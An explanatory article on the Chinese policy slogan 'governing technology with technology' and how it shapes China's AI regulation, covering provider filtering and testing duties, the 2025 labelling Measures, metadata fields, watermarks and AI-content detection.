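# "Governing technology with technology" (以技管技) in Chinese AI regulation

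## What the slogan means and where it comes from

"Governing technology with technology" (以技管技, *yi ji guan ji*) is a slogan in Chinese internet and AI policy. Officials and legal writers use it to mean that the state should address a technology's risks with technical tools as well as legal rules. For example, a law against deceptive videos is hard to enforce if nobody can tell which videos are fake. In AI policy, this idea underlies companies' duties to filter, label, watermark and detect machine-made content, including by refusing certain requests and finding fakes after they are posted.

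以技管技 is short for 以技术管技术, literally "use technology to manage technology". 以 means "by means of", 技 stands for 技术 ("technology"), and 管 means "to manage" or "to control". A close variant, 以技治技, replaces 管 with 治 ("to govern") and means nearly the same thing.

### The regulator and its three rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and leads on the rules for public-facing AI services. It is both a party body and a state body. Editorial commentary in an English version of the CAC's *Introduction to Important Ideology Regarding China as a Cyber Powerhouse* (2023) explains that the CAC is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission within the Communist Party, and that "Cyberspace Administration" is its public name as a regulator. This matters because the CAC is responsible for online propaganda and public opinion as well as rules on software, and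 the slogan has moved between these two areas.

Three rules contain most of the technical duties discussed below. One is the CAC's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), which governs "deep synthesis", the legal term for using deep learning and similar methods to make or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The CAC issued it with the ministries of industry and public security on 25 November 2022, and it took effect on 10 January 2023. It applies to anyone in China who uses such methods to provide an internet information service. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a law-firm guide, lists short-video platforms, AI dubbing and virtual-idol apps among the services the rule may cover.

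The generative AI rule followed in 2023. The CAC published a strict draft in April, and in July seven departments jointly issued an interim version that made more room for innovation. Kawashima's *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (2025) describes this change as abrupt. The rule has been in force since 15 August 2023, according to the law firm 金杜律师事务所's *人工智能的法律探究* (2024), and sets requirements for providers and users of generative AI services. On 7 March 2025, four bodies issued the labelling Measures (CAC, *人工智能生成合成内容标识办法*, 2025), which took effect on 1 September. The Measures bind online services already covered by the deep synthesis rule, the generative AI rule or an earlier rule on recommendation algorithms, and require both labels that users can notice and labels in the file's data.

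### A phrase from cybersecurity

The slogan predates all of these rules. On 19 April 2016 Xi Jinping, China's leader, spoke to a work conference on cybersecurity and "informatization", the official word for the spread of digital technology. The Chinese text of his speech, *在网络安全和信息化工作座谈会上的讲话*, contains the slogan's long form, 以技术管技术, as the second half of the pair 以技术对技术，以技术管技术. The English version on Stanford's DigiChina site, *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization* (2016), translates the pair as "counter technology with technology, manage technology with technology".

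Xi was talking about attacks on networks. The passage belongs to a list of security tasks, under the heading of defence and deterrence, and follows warnings that intruders could tamper with commands to the power grid or steal financial data. Xi described cybersecurity as essentially a contest decided by the relative abilities of attacker and defender. He said that others have aircraft and artillery while "we" still have broadswords and spears, so the two sides' strength must match and technology has to answer technology. He closed with a proverb about evil rising one foot and virtue rising ten. The technology to be managed was the attacker's, and the passage did not discuss AI or the labelling of content.

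Xi also set limits on the idea in the same speech. He said it was out of date to believe that a few security devices and some security software could keep a network safe for good, and he asked for "dynamic and comprehensive" protection. He discussed law separately, in a later passage on internet companies, where he called for faster legislation and better supervision according to law, partly because online fraud was growing and becoming more technical. For online speech, he proposed lawful governance and positive propaganda, and did not use the slogan.

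In September 2018 the CAC's new head, Zhuang Rongwen, applied the slogan to online speech in an essay for *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal. The English text is in DigiChina's *China's New Top Internet Official Lays Out Agenda for Party Control Online* (2018). Zhuang repeated Xi's pair of phrases and wanted them to "penetrate the entire process of online propaganda and public opinion work". This would involve early-warning systems for public sentiment, ways to measure how many people read and liked official messages, and "key management technologies" for recommendation algorithms, short videos, live streaming and social media groups. The slogan had been about intruders trying to get into systems in 2016, so applying it to ordinary services and what their users said on them was a considerable shift. Four years later Zhuang was the first of the three signatories to the deep synthesis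 rule.

It is less clear who shortened the phrase to four characters, or when. Xu Yanhui, a company lawyer, uses the variant 以技治技 for bias in automated decisions in *算法歧视的成因、认定与治理*, alongside 引技入法, "bringing technology into law". Li Qiangzhi, a policy researcher, used it in quotation marks in September 2025, which suggests that the expression was already familiar to readers.

The slogan is not a legal provision either. A company can break the labelling Measures by leaving out a label, but failing to follow the slogan is not itself an offence. Chinese regulations state their aims in their opening articles, and the slogan does not appear in those of the deep synthesis rule or the labelling Measures. Article 1 of the deep synthesis rule names socialist core values, national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations. Article 1 of the Measures begins with the healthy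 development of AI. Both articles then list the laws and regulations they are based on. The uses of the slogan traced here all come from speeches, essays and commentary.

### How the phrase reached AI

Chinese policymakers later extended the slogan to AI. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) lists face-swap apps, investigative journalism and technology companies' public arguments among the influences on China's early binding AI rules.

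Li Qiangzhi made the connection to labelling explicit within days of the Measures taking effect. Li is deputy director of the policy and economics institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research body. Li's "expert interpretation" appeared in 环球网's *以内容标识化解治理困境,筑牢“人工智能+”行动安全底座*. The site credits the text to 网信中国, the CAC's WeChat account, so the regulator had at least chosen to circulate it. Li argued that fakes are hard to recognise because large models can copy the house style of an authoritative newspaper or the manner of a particular person. Li also argued that machine-made content is hard to trace because people can alter and recombine it in bulk and pass it from platform to platform. A label applied when the content is made addresses both problems, and Li called labelling a "key practice" of 以技治技. Li warned that putting it into effect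 would take more than adding technology, since much depends on how mature the tools are and how far industries differ.

Xi returned to the subject that November, in a speech on governing online content at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group. According to Xinhua's summary, *Strengthen the Long-Term Mechanism for Online Ecosystem Governance* (2025), he said AI and big data bring "new challenges" for this work but also "supporting conditions". The summary does not contain the slogan, but it contains a similar idea, that the technology causing the problems also provides some of the means of control. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University institute that translated the summary, concluded that Xi appears to see AI more as a help than as a threat to party control of the Chinese internet.

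Zhong Ruiyou, who heads the Jinhua city procuratorate, uses the phrase more precisely in *让人工智能在法治轨道上向善而行* (2026). Zhong divides the control of AI crime into three stages. Before any harm occurs, companies should build content filters, copyright screening, privacy protection and checks for false output into their systems. After harm occurs, courts need clearer rules on fault, causation and electronic evidence. Zhong uses 以技术管技术 only for the stage in between, to mean a real-time monitoring system that works across departments and platforms to identify and block dangerous prompts, high-risk accounts and unlawful content.

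### Three readings and a cloned voice

The slogan has thus covered different programmes. Li's labels are controls built into the product. Zhong's monitoring system, like most of what Zhuang wanted, gives overseers better tools. In 2016 Xi wanted defence to keep pace with attack. People who use the slogan seldom say which of these they mean, and the three often overlap.

A fraud that Zhong describes helps distinguish them. A swindler obtains a few photographs and a short voice recording of a victim's friend or relative, uses them to produce a convincing imitation, and asks the victim for a loan or a transfer. Zhong writes that ordinary people cannot detect the imitation with the naked eye. Suppose the swindler uses only a cloned voice.

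If the slogan means building controls into the product, the first party to act is the company whose software cloned the voice, which could refuse a suspicious request or mark the result. Article 4 of the labelling Measures, reproduced in *9月起施行！网信办发布AI生成合成内容标识办法*, provides for a notice, such as a spoken one, at the start, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle of an audio clip. A victim who hears it may well hang up. *管住AI解决问题的能力* (2026), a commentary from the overseas edition of the *People's Daily* that appeared in 法治日报, takes a similar approach. It discusses what happens to personal information once somebody can clone a face and a voice, and recommends moving from reacting to problems to preventing them, with governance requirements embedded in design, development and testing. The weakness of building the control into the product is that a swindler can escape it by cutting out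 the notice or using a tool that never added one.

With better tools for overseers, the work would fall to platforms, police and prosecutors. They might notice an account that imitates many people, block it, and warn those it has contacted. Zhong also wants prosecutors to use technical review of electronic data to reconstruct how a crime was done and what the suspect intended. These measures don't rely on safeguards in the swindler's tool, but they work only if overseers can see the activity. A voice clone made on a private computer and played over the phone may never pass through a system they monitor. To catch more fraud, they have to monitor more people, including many who are doing nothing wrong.

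Keeping defence level with attack would mean improving the checks that a fake voice has to fool, such as a bank's voice verification. The *People's Daily* commentary mentions a similar court case, in which criminals used AI-generated moving video of a face to get past a platform's face verification. By Xi's original logic, the platform's technology had fallen behind the attackers' and it needed a better check, but attackers will then make better fakes. The cybersecurity chapter of the CAC's 2023 book uses the proverb from Xi's speech to make the point that this contest is never permanently settled, and concedes that attack is often easier than defence.

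This last reading is the most faithful to the 2016 speech and the hardest to write into a rule. An inspector can check whether an audio file carries a label, but has to judge whether a bank's defences are "level" with the newest cloning software, and the answer may change within months. That probably partly explains why the slogan has come to be used more for labels and monitoring, which a regulator can order and then check.

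### Law, management and technique

The slogan is easily confused with 依法治网, governing the internet according to law. Chen (2025), in *习近平法治思想中的依法治网理论*, treats law as the "foundational means" of internet governance within Xi's legal thought. Zhuang ranked the two similarly in 2018, calling technical management "crucial" and governance by law "the guarantee". Law determines who must act, what they must do and what happens if they fail. A technical tool can carry out such a duty or help show that somebody has neglected it, but it cannot create the duty. Officials generally ask for several instruments at once. At the Politburo session Xi named educational, administrative and legal methods, and at a conference in Wuzhen the same month senior officials called for legal "red lines", ethics guidelines and technical standards together (China Daily, 2025).

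The other related phrase is 技管结合, "combining technology and management". Here 管 is a noun meaning management, which includes staff duties, procedures, inspections and accountability for mistakes, whereas in 以技管技 it is a verb and technology is the means of managing. A bank that installs software to detect cloned voices is using technology against technology. If it also tells its clerks to call the customer back on a known number before a large transfer, it is combining technology with management, and the call may well do more good than the software. The CAC's 2023 book leans towards this approach where it describes many security problems as failures of awareness rather than of technology.

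Li describes 技治+法治, "technical governance plus rule of law", as a double line of defence. In the labelling system, the two halves depend on each other. The technical half is the label itself, including data in the file that describe the content and give the name or code of the service that made it. The legal half divides responsibility among the services that generate content, the platforms that spread it, the app stores and the users. It also ties labelling to the algorithm filings and security assessments already required of companies. In the cloned-voice case, the police could use data in the audio file to trace the service that produced it, provided that nobody has stripped the data out. Whether that service neglected a duty is then a legal question, and the swindler is guilty of fraud whether or not the audio was labelled. Li wants machine-made content to be identifiable, traceable and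 accountable. Labels can help with the first two, but accountability requires a legal rule and an authority willing to apply it.

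## Filtering, testing and record-keeping by AI providers

The deep synthesis rule and the generative AI rule both make the provider, meaning a company that offers an AI generation service to the public, responsible for the first round of control. The provider must check its system's inputs and outputs, keep records, and account for all this to the authorities. An ordinary public chatbot generally falls under both rules, because Article 23 of the deep synthesis rule counts question-and-answer dialogue as deep synthesis.

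### Reviews, identity checks and logs

The main filtering duty is in Article 10 of the Chinese central government's deep synthesis rule, the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). Providers must review users' inputs and the system's outputs, by technical or manual means. They must also build a database of features for recognising unlawful and harmful content, with standards and procedures for adding entries. The rule lets each company decide what counts as a feature, which might be a forbidden phrase or the digital fingerprint of a known image.

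A provider that finds such content must deal with it, save a record and, under the Chinese text of Article 10, report promptly to the cyberspace authorities. It can warn the user, restrict functions, suspend the service or close the account. Article 9 requires it to verify its users' identities, for example through a mobile number, an identity card number or the state's online identity service. Unverified users may not use its publishing functions. Articles 10 and 16 require logs but set no retention period, and Article 16 refers companies to other laws and regulations.

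In the cloned-voice fraud described earlier, these duties would help mainly after the fraud had taken place. If the swindler used a Chinese app, police might use the log and the verified phone number to trace the audio to an account. The rules do less to prevent such fraud. Article 14 requires an app that edits faces or voices to prompt its users to inform the person concerned and get that person's separate consent. It does not require the app to check that they did, and a swindler will ignore the prompt.

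Article 15 of the rule also requires suppliers of certain tools to carry out a security assessment or hire a specialist body to do so. This applies to tools that generate or edit faces, voices or other biometric information, and to tools that depict objects or scenes touching on national security or the national image. Article 20 extends assessment to new products with "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization", a phrase that neither rule defines. Article 19 requires providers of such services, and the companies that supply their technology, to file their algorithms with the authorities. According to a Guangzhou government guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the main papers for an algorithm filing are a letter of commitment, an account of how the company meets its responsibilities for algorithm safety, a self-assessment report and the text for publication.

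As a second check, Article 13 of the deep synthesis rule requires app stores to verify an app's assessment and filing, and to refuse or remove apps that break the rules. On 31 July 2023 a leading store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services, as the lawyers Xie and Zhao reported that August in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. The store's operator told developers that they lacked the necessary licence and referred them to the deep synthesis rule.

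### Training data and retraining

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) also regulate how companies make their models. Article 7 requires providers to use data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Providers must also take "effective measures" to make training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. If people label the data by hand, Article 8 requires providers to set clear labelling rules, carry out spot checks and train staff. These requirements do not apply to models that a company or university never offers to the public in mainland China (Article 2).

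Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of online content, so a chatbot company can't treat an unlawful answer as someone else's speech. When the provider discovers unlawful content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem by means such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. Further training is meant to change what the model tends to produce. A filter that blocks one bad answer leaves the model unchanged, so a rephrased question may produce the same answer again.

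The April 2023 draft gave companies three months to prevent a repeat through such training. The Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023) notes that the final text dropped this deadline and a requirement to verify users' real names. Dropping the deadline was probably wise, since nobody can promise that a retrained model will never again produce a given kind of content. The loss of the real-name requirement matters less than it seems, because the deep synthesis rule still requires identity checks for the services it covers.

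The rule also requires companies to keep records when users do something illegal (Article 14), but forbids them from unlawfully retaining inputs and usage records that could identify a user (Article 11). Companies have to work out for themselves how much to keep within these limits.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can sway or mobilise the public. Officials also run a separate "large-model filing" for generative services. A provincial office passes these filings to the national CAC. Under Article 19, inspectors can require a provider to explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work.

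### From duties to numbers

The phrase "effective measures" is too vague for an engineer to test a model against. In February 2024, TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued more testable requirements in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The document directed providers to assess themselves against its provisions and submit the report when they filed. If a company did the assessment in-house, the people responsible for the company, for the assessment as a whole and for its legal part all had to sign.

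The current text is GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. Its English title is *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025). The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but its introduction describes it as support for filing, testing and evaluation, so a company that wants its filing accepted has good reason to meet it. The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", from subversion to pornography and false information, nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations, seven are violations of other people's rights, and two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

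| Item | Figure in GB/T 45654-2025 | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Source of training data | Rejected if more than 5% of a sample is unlawful or harmful, before or after collection | Main text |
| Filtered training data | At least 96% clean in a manual sample of 4,000 items per data type; at least 98% when software checks a tenth of the data | Appendix B |
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries, updated weekly | Appendix B |
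| Test bank for outputs | At least 2,000 questions, updated monthly | Appendix B |
| Model's answers | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | Main text; Appendix B sets samples of 1,000 questions |
| Questions to refuse | Bank of at least 500; model refuses at least 95% of a sample of 300 | Appendix B |
| Questions to answer | Bank of at least 500; model refuses at most 5% of a sample of 300 | Appendix B |

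The 5% limit on sources and the 90% pass rate are in the main text, and the other figures are in an appendix of reference methods. The 90% pass rate applies to the model's raw output, before any live filtering, and the test questions deliberately probe the 31 risks, so allowing 100 bad answers in 1,000 is less lax than it may look.

The bank of questions that a model should answer is meant to catch models that pass by refusing anything sensitive. Its questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A chatbot that refuses all questions about Chinese history should therefore fail. If it does answer them, its answers are judged against the list of risks.

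Companies have a lot of freedom within these numbers. The standard requires at least 200 keywords for each of the eight core-values risks and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination, which accounts for 2,500 of the 10,000. Companies choose how to spread the rest, and they also write the test questions and the criteria for marking them. A model that refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse would still, by chance, reach 95% on about one in ten random samples of 300, and the standard does not limit how often a company may repeat the test.

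The thresholds barely changed between 2024 and 2025, but some firm instructions disappeared. In 2024, TC260 told providers to take measures such as suspending a user after three unlawful or harmful inputs in a row, or five in a day. The 2025 standard only requires providers to set and publish a limit. The 2024 document also barred training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules, and required anyone building on another company's model to use one already on file. The 2025 standard omits both rules. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated both documents, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts of the 2025 standard are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

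### A chatbot from data to launch

Suppose a small company wants to train a public text chatbot in Chinese and English, and its staff are considering a large web forum as a source of training data. They draw 1,000 posts at random. A classifier (a model that sorts content into categories) flags 70, and staff confirm that 62 of these are unlawful or harmful. That is 6.2% of the sample, which is over the limit, so the staff exclude the forum. No official takes part, though an assessor may later ask to see the record.

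The company then filters everything it has collected, using keywords, classifiers and manual checks. Software makes nearly all the decisions because nobody can read a whole training set. Staff check a random sample of 4,000 items, of which no more than 160 can be bad. Next they prepare examples of safe answers for further training. One person labels each example and a different person must approve it.

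Staff then test the model with 1,000 questions and judge 930 of the answers clean, which is enough to pass. A parallel check by software gives a similar result. The model refuses 290 of the 300 questions it should refuse, which also passes. But it also refuses 24 of the 300 it should answer. The limit is 15, so staff have to retrain the model and test it again. The company or an assessor it hires makes all of these judgements.

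Filing is the first stage at which an official makes a decision. The company submits its assessment, the provincial office forwards the file to the CAC, and the CAC decides whether to accept it. Neither the generative AI rule nor the standard specifies which tests officials must run themselves at this stage. If the company had instead built its chatbot by calling a model already on file, it would only have had to register with the local office.

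Filings and registrations are growing quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 filed services and 435 registered applications at the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026 the totals were 1,245 and 955, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), with 133 filings and 224 registrations added in September and October. At that pace, officials probably rely heavily on what companies report about themselves. Once a chatbot is live, the company must display the model's name and filing number.

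A user might ask the chatbot to write a message from a friend who is in hospital and urgently needs a loan. Every word in the request is ordinary, so a keyword list will probably miss it. A classifier may detect the pattern of a scam, or the model may refuse by itself. Either way, software decides within moments. If the user keeps trying, the company should suspend them once they reach its published limit. Staff later monitor complaints and changes in national policy, and decide what to add to the keyword list and when to retrain. If they discover that the user is running a fraud, they must report it, and an official decides what happens next.

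The standard is much less demanding about this live stage than about the model. According to its Chinese text, an assessor checks that the company's documents describe how inputs are screened, that users can see the rule on suspensions, and that there are enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. The assessor also interviews the monitors. The standard sets no pass rate for the live filter and no limit on how many harmless questions it may block, whereas the model itself may refuse at most 5% of the questions it should answer.

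### Public targets, private tools

Most of the "technology" used to govern technology is thus private. The state defines prohibited content, accepts or rejects filings, carries out inspections, and can order a service to suspend operations. Companies build the classifiers, keyword lists and test banks, keep the logs, and make almost all individual decisions.

Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft the 2025 standard that sets the targets, alongside the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. A practical argument for relying on companies is that they know what their models can do, and no regulator could easily build and maintain a separate filter for each of 1,245 services. But a company then largely designs its own tests and grades the results. Two companies can also treat the same question differently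 while both comply, and one that fears punishment has an incentive to block too much, which is part of the wider objection to filtering as censorship.

Foreign services are the main exception. Under Article 20 of the generative AI rule, if a service offered from outside mainland China breaks the rules, the CAC notifies "relevant organs" to take technical measures against it. These measures do not depend on the provider's own tools or cooperation.

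The reliance on companies is greatest for models that run on a user's own phone. Three of the services filed in September and October 2026 were of this kind. The State Administration for Market Regulation's standard requires the provider to install on the device a security module that checks the model's output against a keyword list and keeps a log. The list updates when the device is online, so a phone that stays offline keeps using an old list.

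## Labels, watermarks and platform checks

A filter works only inside one provider's service. Once a user saves a generated video and posts it elsewhere, the provider can no longer block it, so Chinese rules require providers to mark files before they leave the service. Platforms that distribute user uploads, such as short-video apps, must then look for the marks and warn viewers. Li Qiangzhi called this arrangement a key practice of 以技治技. Officials built it in stages between 2022 and 2025.

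### The duties of 2022 and 2023

Article 16 of the Chinese central government's deep synthesis rule requires providers to attach a technical mark to content that users make or edit with their service, without interfering with use. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label where the content might confuse or mislead the public. The label requirement covers chatbots and writing tools that imitate people, synthetic voices, face generation and face swapping, realistic virtual scenes, and any other service that generates or significantly alters content. For services outside this list, the provider only has to offer a labelling function and tell users about it. Article 18 forbids anyone from deleting, altering or hiding these marks by technical means.

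The deep synthesis rule didn't specify how big a label should be or what the technical mark should contain. The generative AI rule of 2023 added no detail, since its Article 12 only requires providers to label their output as the deep synthesis rule requires. TC260 filled in the detail in a practice guide, released ten days after the generative AI rule took effect. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy (2023), the guide required a notice in an image or video to fill at least 0.3% of the screen or be at least 20 pixels tall. Files also needed metadata (descriptive information stored alongside the content) with three items: the provider's name, the time and a content number.

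The guide also called for watermarks in images, audio and video. A watermark is a signal that software can read, hidden in the content itself, such as in pixels or sound. It had to include at least the provider's name and survive cutting, so the whole signal should be present in any five seconds of video, any ten seconds of audio, and any piece of an image that covered more than half the picture and measured at least 384 by 384 pixels. Providers also needed a tool to read the signal. The 2025 rules are less strict about watermarks.

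### The 2025 Measures

In a press Q&A accompanying the labelling Measures, the CAC said it wanted labels to show which content is generated, who generated it and where it came from. The Measures define explicit labels, which are notices that users can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are marks in the file's data.

Article 4 requires services on the 2022 list to add explicit labels. For text and audio, the provider can put the label in the content or on the screen around it. Images must have a label in the picture, and videos must have one in the opening frame and another around the player. If users can download, copy or export the result, the file itself must contain the explicit label.

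Article 5 covers implicit labels. Providers must state in the metadata that the content is AI-made and include their own name or code and a content number. The article encourages watermarks but does not require them. The CAC explained that hidden marks in text and watermarks in multimedia files were still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs.

The technical part of that explanation is now less convincing for text. Google extended its SynthID watermark to text from its Gemini models in 2024, according to 科技日报's *隐形水印上线，AI写作开始留痕* (2026), and Anthropic announced hidden watermarks for text from Claude models released from August 2026 onwards. The point about cost is stronger, because a small app can write a line of metadata for almost nothing, while a durable watermark takes work to build and test. But a paragraph pasted from a chatbot into a message has no file to hold metadata,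 so under the Chinese rules it can circulate without any hidden mark.

Some users have good reasons to want a copy without the explicit label, for example to edit it into a film. Article 9 of the Measures lets a provider supply one on request, if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps a record of the recipient for at least six months. The user must still declare and label the content before publishing it. The article waives only the explicit label, so the metadata stays in the file and a platform can still find it.

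App stores must also ask developers whether an app generates content with AI and, if so, check its labelling materials (Article 7). Providers must explain their labels in the user agreement (Article 8). Users who publish AI-made content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function (Article 10).

Article 10 also extends the old ban on removing labels to forging them, supplying tools or services for tampering, and harming other people's rights through improper labelling, which might include labelling a rival's real photograph as AI-made. However, the bans on removing, altering, hiding or forging labels, and on helping others do so, cover only "malicious" acts, a term the Measures do not define. The Measures also set no penalties of their own. Article 13 leaves violations to the relevant departments to handle under existing laws and rules.

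Special rules for particular fields also take precedence over the Measures. Broadcasting officials said in September 2026 that programmes made with AI must carry a label and that people must review the key stages of production and the finished programme, according to 财联社's *严禁AI魔改 广电总局：使用AI的广电视听节目必须添加内容标识* (2026).

### Wording, size and position

The Measures leave the practical details to GB 45438-2025, a national standard that took effect on the same day. Its number has no "T", which means it is mandatory, unlike the standard for testing chatbots. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* describes such standards as having almost the force of law and sometimes mattering more to compliance staff than the legal text.

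Most labels must contain "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, 人工智能, together with 生成 ("generated") or 合成 ("synthesised"). The other requirements depend on the medium.

| Medium | Form | Position | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a corner mark containing "AI" | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | Clearly legible |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Lettering 5% as tall as the shortest side |
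| Audio | Spoken words, or a rhythm | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | Speech at normal speed; rhythm clearly audible |
| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame; optional later | Lettering 5% as tall as the shortest side, for 2 seconds |
| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame; optional later | Lettering 5% as tall as the shortest side |
| Chat window or other interface | Words | Always on display, near the content or elsewhere on the screen | Clearly legible |

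On a phone video 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 tall, the lettering must be at least 54 pixels high, nearly three times the 2023 guide's minimum of 20. Anyone who looks away at the start will still miss a two-second label, which is presumably why the Measures also require a notice around the player.

The audio rhythm, short-long-short-short, is Morse code for "AI". A provider could comply with the standard by labeling a cloned voice this way, but the victim of the fraud described earlier would probably hear four beeps and ignore them. A spoken notice would be much more useful to that person.

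### What the file records

The implicit label is a short string of text in the file's metadata, under a name that includes "AIGC", for "AI-generated content". GB 45438-2025 gives it seven fields. Suppose a user generates a video of a flooded street with App A and then posts it on Platform B, a short-video service. The last two columns of the table show what the file would then contain, with invented numbers.

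| Field | What it records | When App A exports the video | After upload to Platform B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Whether the content is AI-made (1), possibly AI-made (2) or suspected to be (3) | 1 | 1 |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the generation service | App A | App A |
| ProduceID | That service's unique number for the content | A-100 | A-100 |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security data from the generation service | Signature, if used | Signature, if used |
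| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform | App A | Platform B |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for the content | A-100 | B-200 |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security data from the platform | Empty | Signature, if used |

App A first fills in the platform fields with its own details because no platform has handled the video yet. No field records the user's name, the prompt or the time of creation, although the 2023 guide called for the time. To find out who made the flood video, police must therefore give App A the number A-100 and ask for its logs. No field records how much of a video is AI-made either, so the string doesn't show whether the flood is wholly synthetic or the footage is real with a synthetic sky.

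TC260 has published further guides so that different companies' software can read the same string. A March 2025 guide sets out codes for identifying companies, according to a CAC statement on zgm.cn (2025). Others came out only days before the Measures took effect. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Video Content* describes one, dated 28 August, that specifies where to store the string in MP4, MOV and other video files and gives worked examples using the common software tools ffmpeg and exiftool. MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025) lists six guides in that batch, including one on protecting metadata and one on a detection framework.

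### From upload to repost

When the flood video arrives, Platform B must check its metadata. The Label field contains a 1, a result that Inside Privacy (2025) calls "confirmed". Article 6 of the Measures therefore requires the platform to display a clear notice that the video is AI-generated. Viewers see App A's lettering for the first two seconds and Platform B's notice around the video. Platform B also writes its own name and number into the file.

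A second user downloads the video and reposts it on Platform C. If the metadata is intact, Platform C also reads a 1 and shows the same notice. The standard allows only one implicit label in a file's metadata, so Platform C's details presumably replace Platform B's. In that case the file identifies the service that made the video and the last platform to handle it, but not the platforms in between. Investigators would have to trace those through the platforms' own records.

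Now suppose the second user records the video from a phone screen instead. The phone creates a new file, which has no AIGC string. What Platform C tells its viewers then depends on what else it can find:

- If the user declares that the video is AI-made, the result is "possible". Viewers see a notice that the content may be AI-generated, and the platform writes a 2.
- If the user says nothing but the platform detects App A's lettering or other traces of AI, the result is "suspected". The notice is worded accordingly, and the platform writes a 3.
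- If the user has also cropped out the lettering and the platform detects nothing, viewers see no notice. The file looks like any other phone recording.

The order of the notices is a little strange, because a video that its uploader declares to be AI-generated gets a weaker notice than one with an AI label in its metadata, and a video with "AI-generated" written in its corner may get only "suspected". The Measures give no reason for this. A plausible one is that anyone can tick a box or type those words over real footage. But anyone with ordinary editing software can also add the 1 that marks a file as AI-generated to a real video's metadata, or delete it from a fake video's.

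The reserved fields partly address forgery. The standard gives the example of a digital signature, a code that a company computes from the metadata so that software can detect later changes. A signature can expose a forged or altered label if the platform can check it. Signatures can't restore a deleted label, however, and companies don't have to use them.

Article 6 also has a gap for reposted files. It covers files clearly marked as AI-made and files with no implicit label, but a file that left Platform C marked 3 fits neither description well. It would be sensible for the next platform to repeat the "suspected" notice.

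These differences matter most to people whose own work a platform has flagged. Zhang Jiyu, a law scholar at Renmin University, argued in CCTV News's *明起AI生成内容必须“亮明身份”* (2025) that platforms could take stricter measures where an implicit label establishes that content is AI-made. Where an algorithm has only inferred it, users should have an easier way to object and should not face serious punishment. The Measures contain no such graduated rules. CCTV News reported in November 2026 that the Beijing Internet Court had heard a case from a user whose original work a platform had judged to be unlabelled AI content.

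Platforms have also made it harder to post without a label. When the Measures took effect, Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, said it would add labels where creators had failed to, according to Zhang's *China enforces AI labeling rules as deepfakes proliferate*. In May 2026 the CAC told video platforms to make every uploader choose one of six tags before posting. CCTV News's *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026) lists them as fictional performance, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted material, personal opinion and "no label needed", which viewers do not see. The person reposting the flood video could truthfully choose "reposted material" and never mention AI, although Article 10 of the Measures would still require a declaration.

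### What metadata, watermarks and detection can prove

Metadata works only if the generation service writes it, each app that handles the file preserves it, and the platform looks in the right place. A file can lose it during uploading, conversion or editing, as 科技日报 notes of C2PA, an international metadata standard. Formats also differ. IPTC's *China and Spain introduce AI generated content labelling requirements* describes a property called Digital Source Type as the global standard for identifying AI-made images and video, and lists Meta, Apple and Google among its users. A Chinese platform that searched only for the AIGC string would miss a foreign file marked this way. The AIGC string names the service that supposedly made the content, and a valid signature makes that claim much more credible.

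A generation service embeds a watermark in the picture or sound itself, and a checker needs the right tool to read it. A good watermark may survive the screen recording that stripped the flood video of its metadata. It would then link the copy to App A, which is better evidence than a general suspicion that AI was used. But GB 45438-2025 permits watermarks without requiring them or setting a common format, so Platform C could read App A's watermark only if App A had shared its tool. Watermarks can also degrade. According to 科技日报, Anthropic has acknowledged that heavy editing, translation or mixing with other text can make the watermark in Claude's writing undetectable.

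Detection means estimating from the content's own features whether AI made it, without relying on a label. It needs nothing from the company that generated the content, so it is the only one of these methods that can work when a tool never marked its output. However, it gives only an estimate and usually cannot identify the source. 科技日报 gives the example of the novel *Daggermouth*. A study of more than 14,000 e-books classed 60% of the novel's text as AI-written, but the novelist firmly denied using generative AI. The newspaper comments that a result of "looks like AI" does not prove that AI wrote the book.

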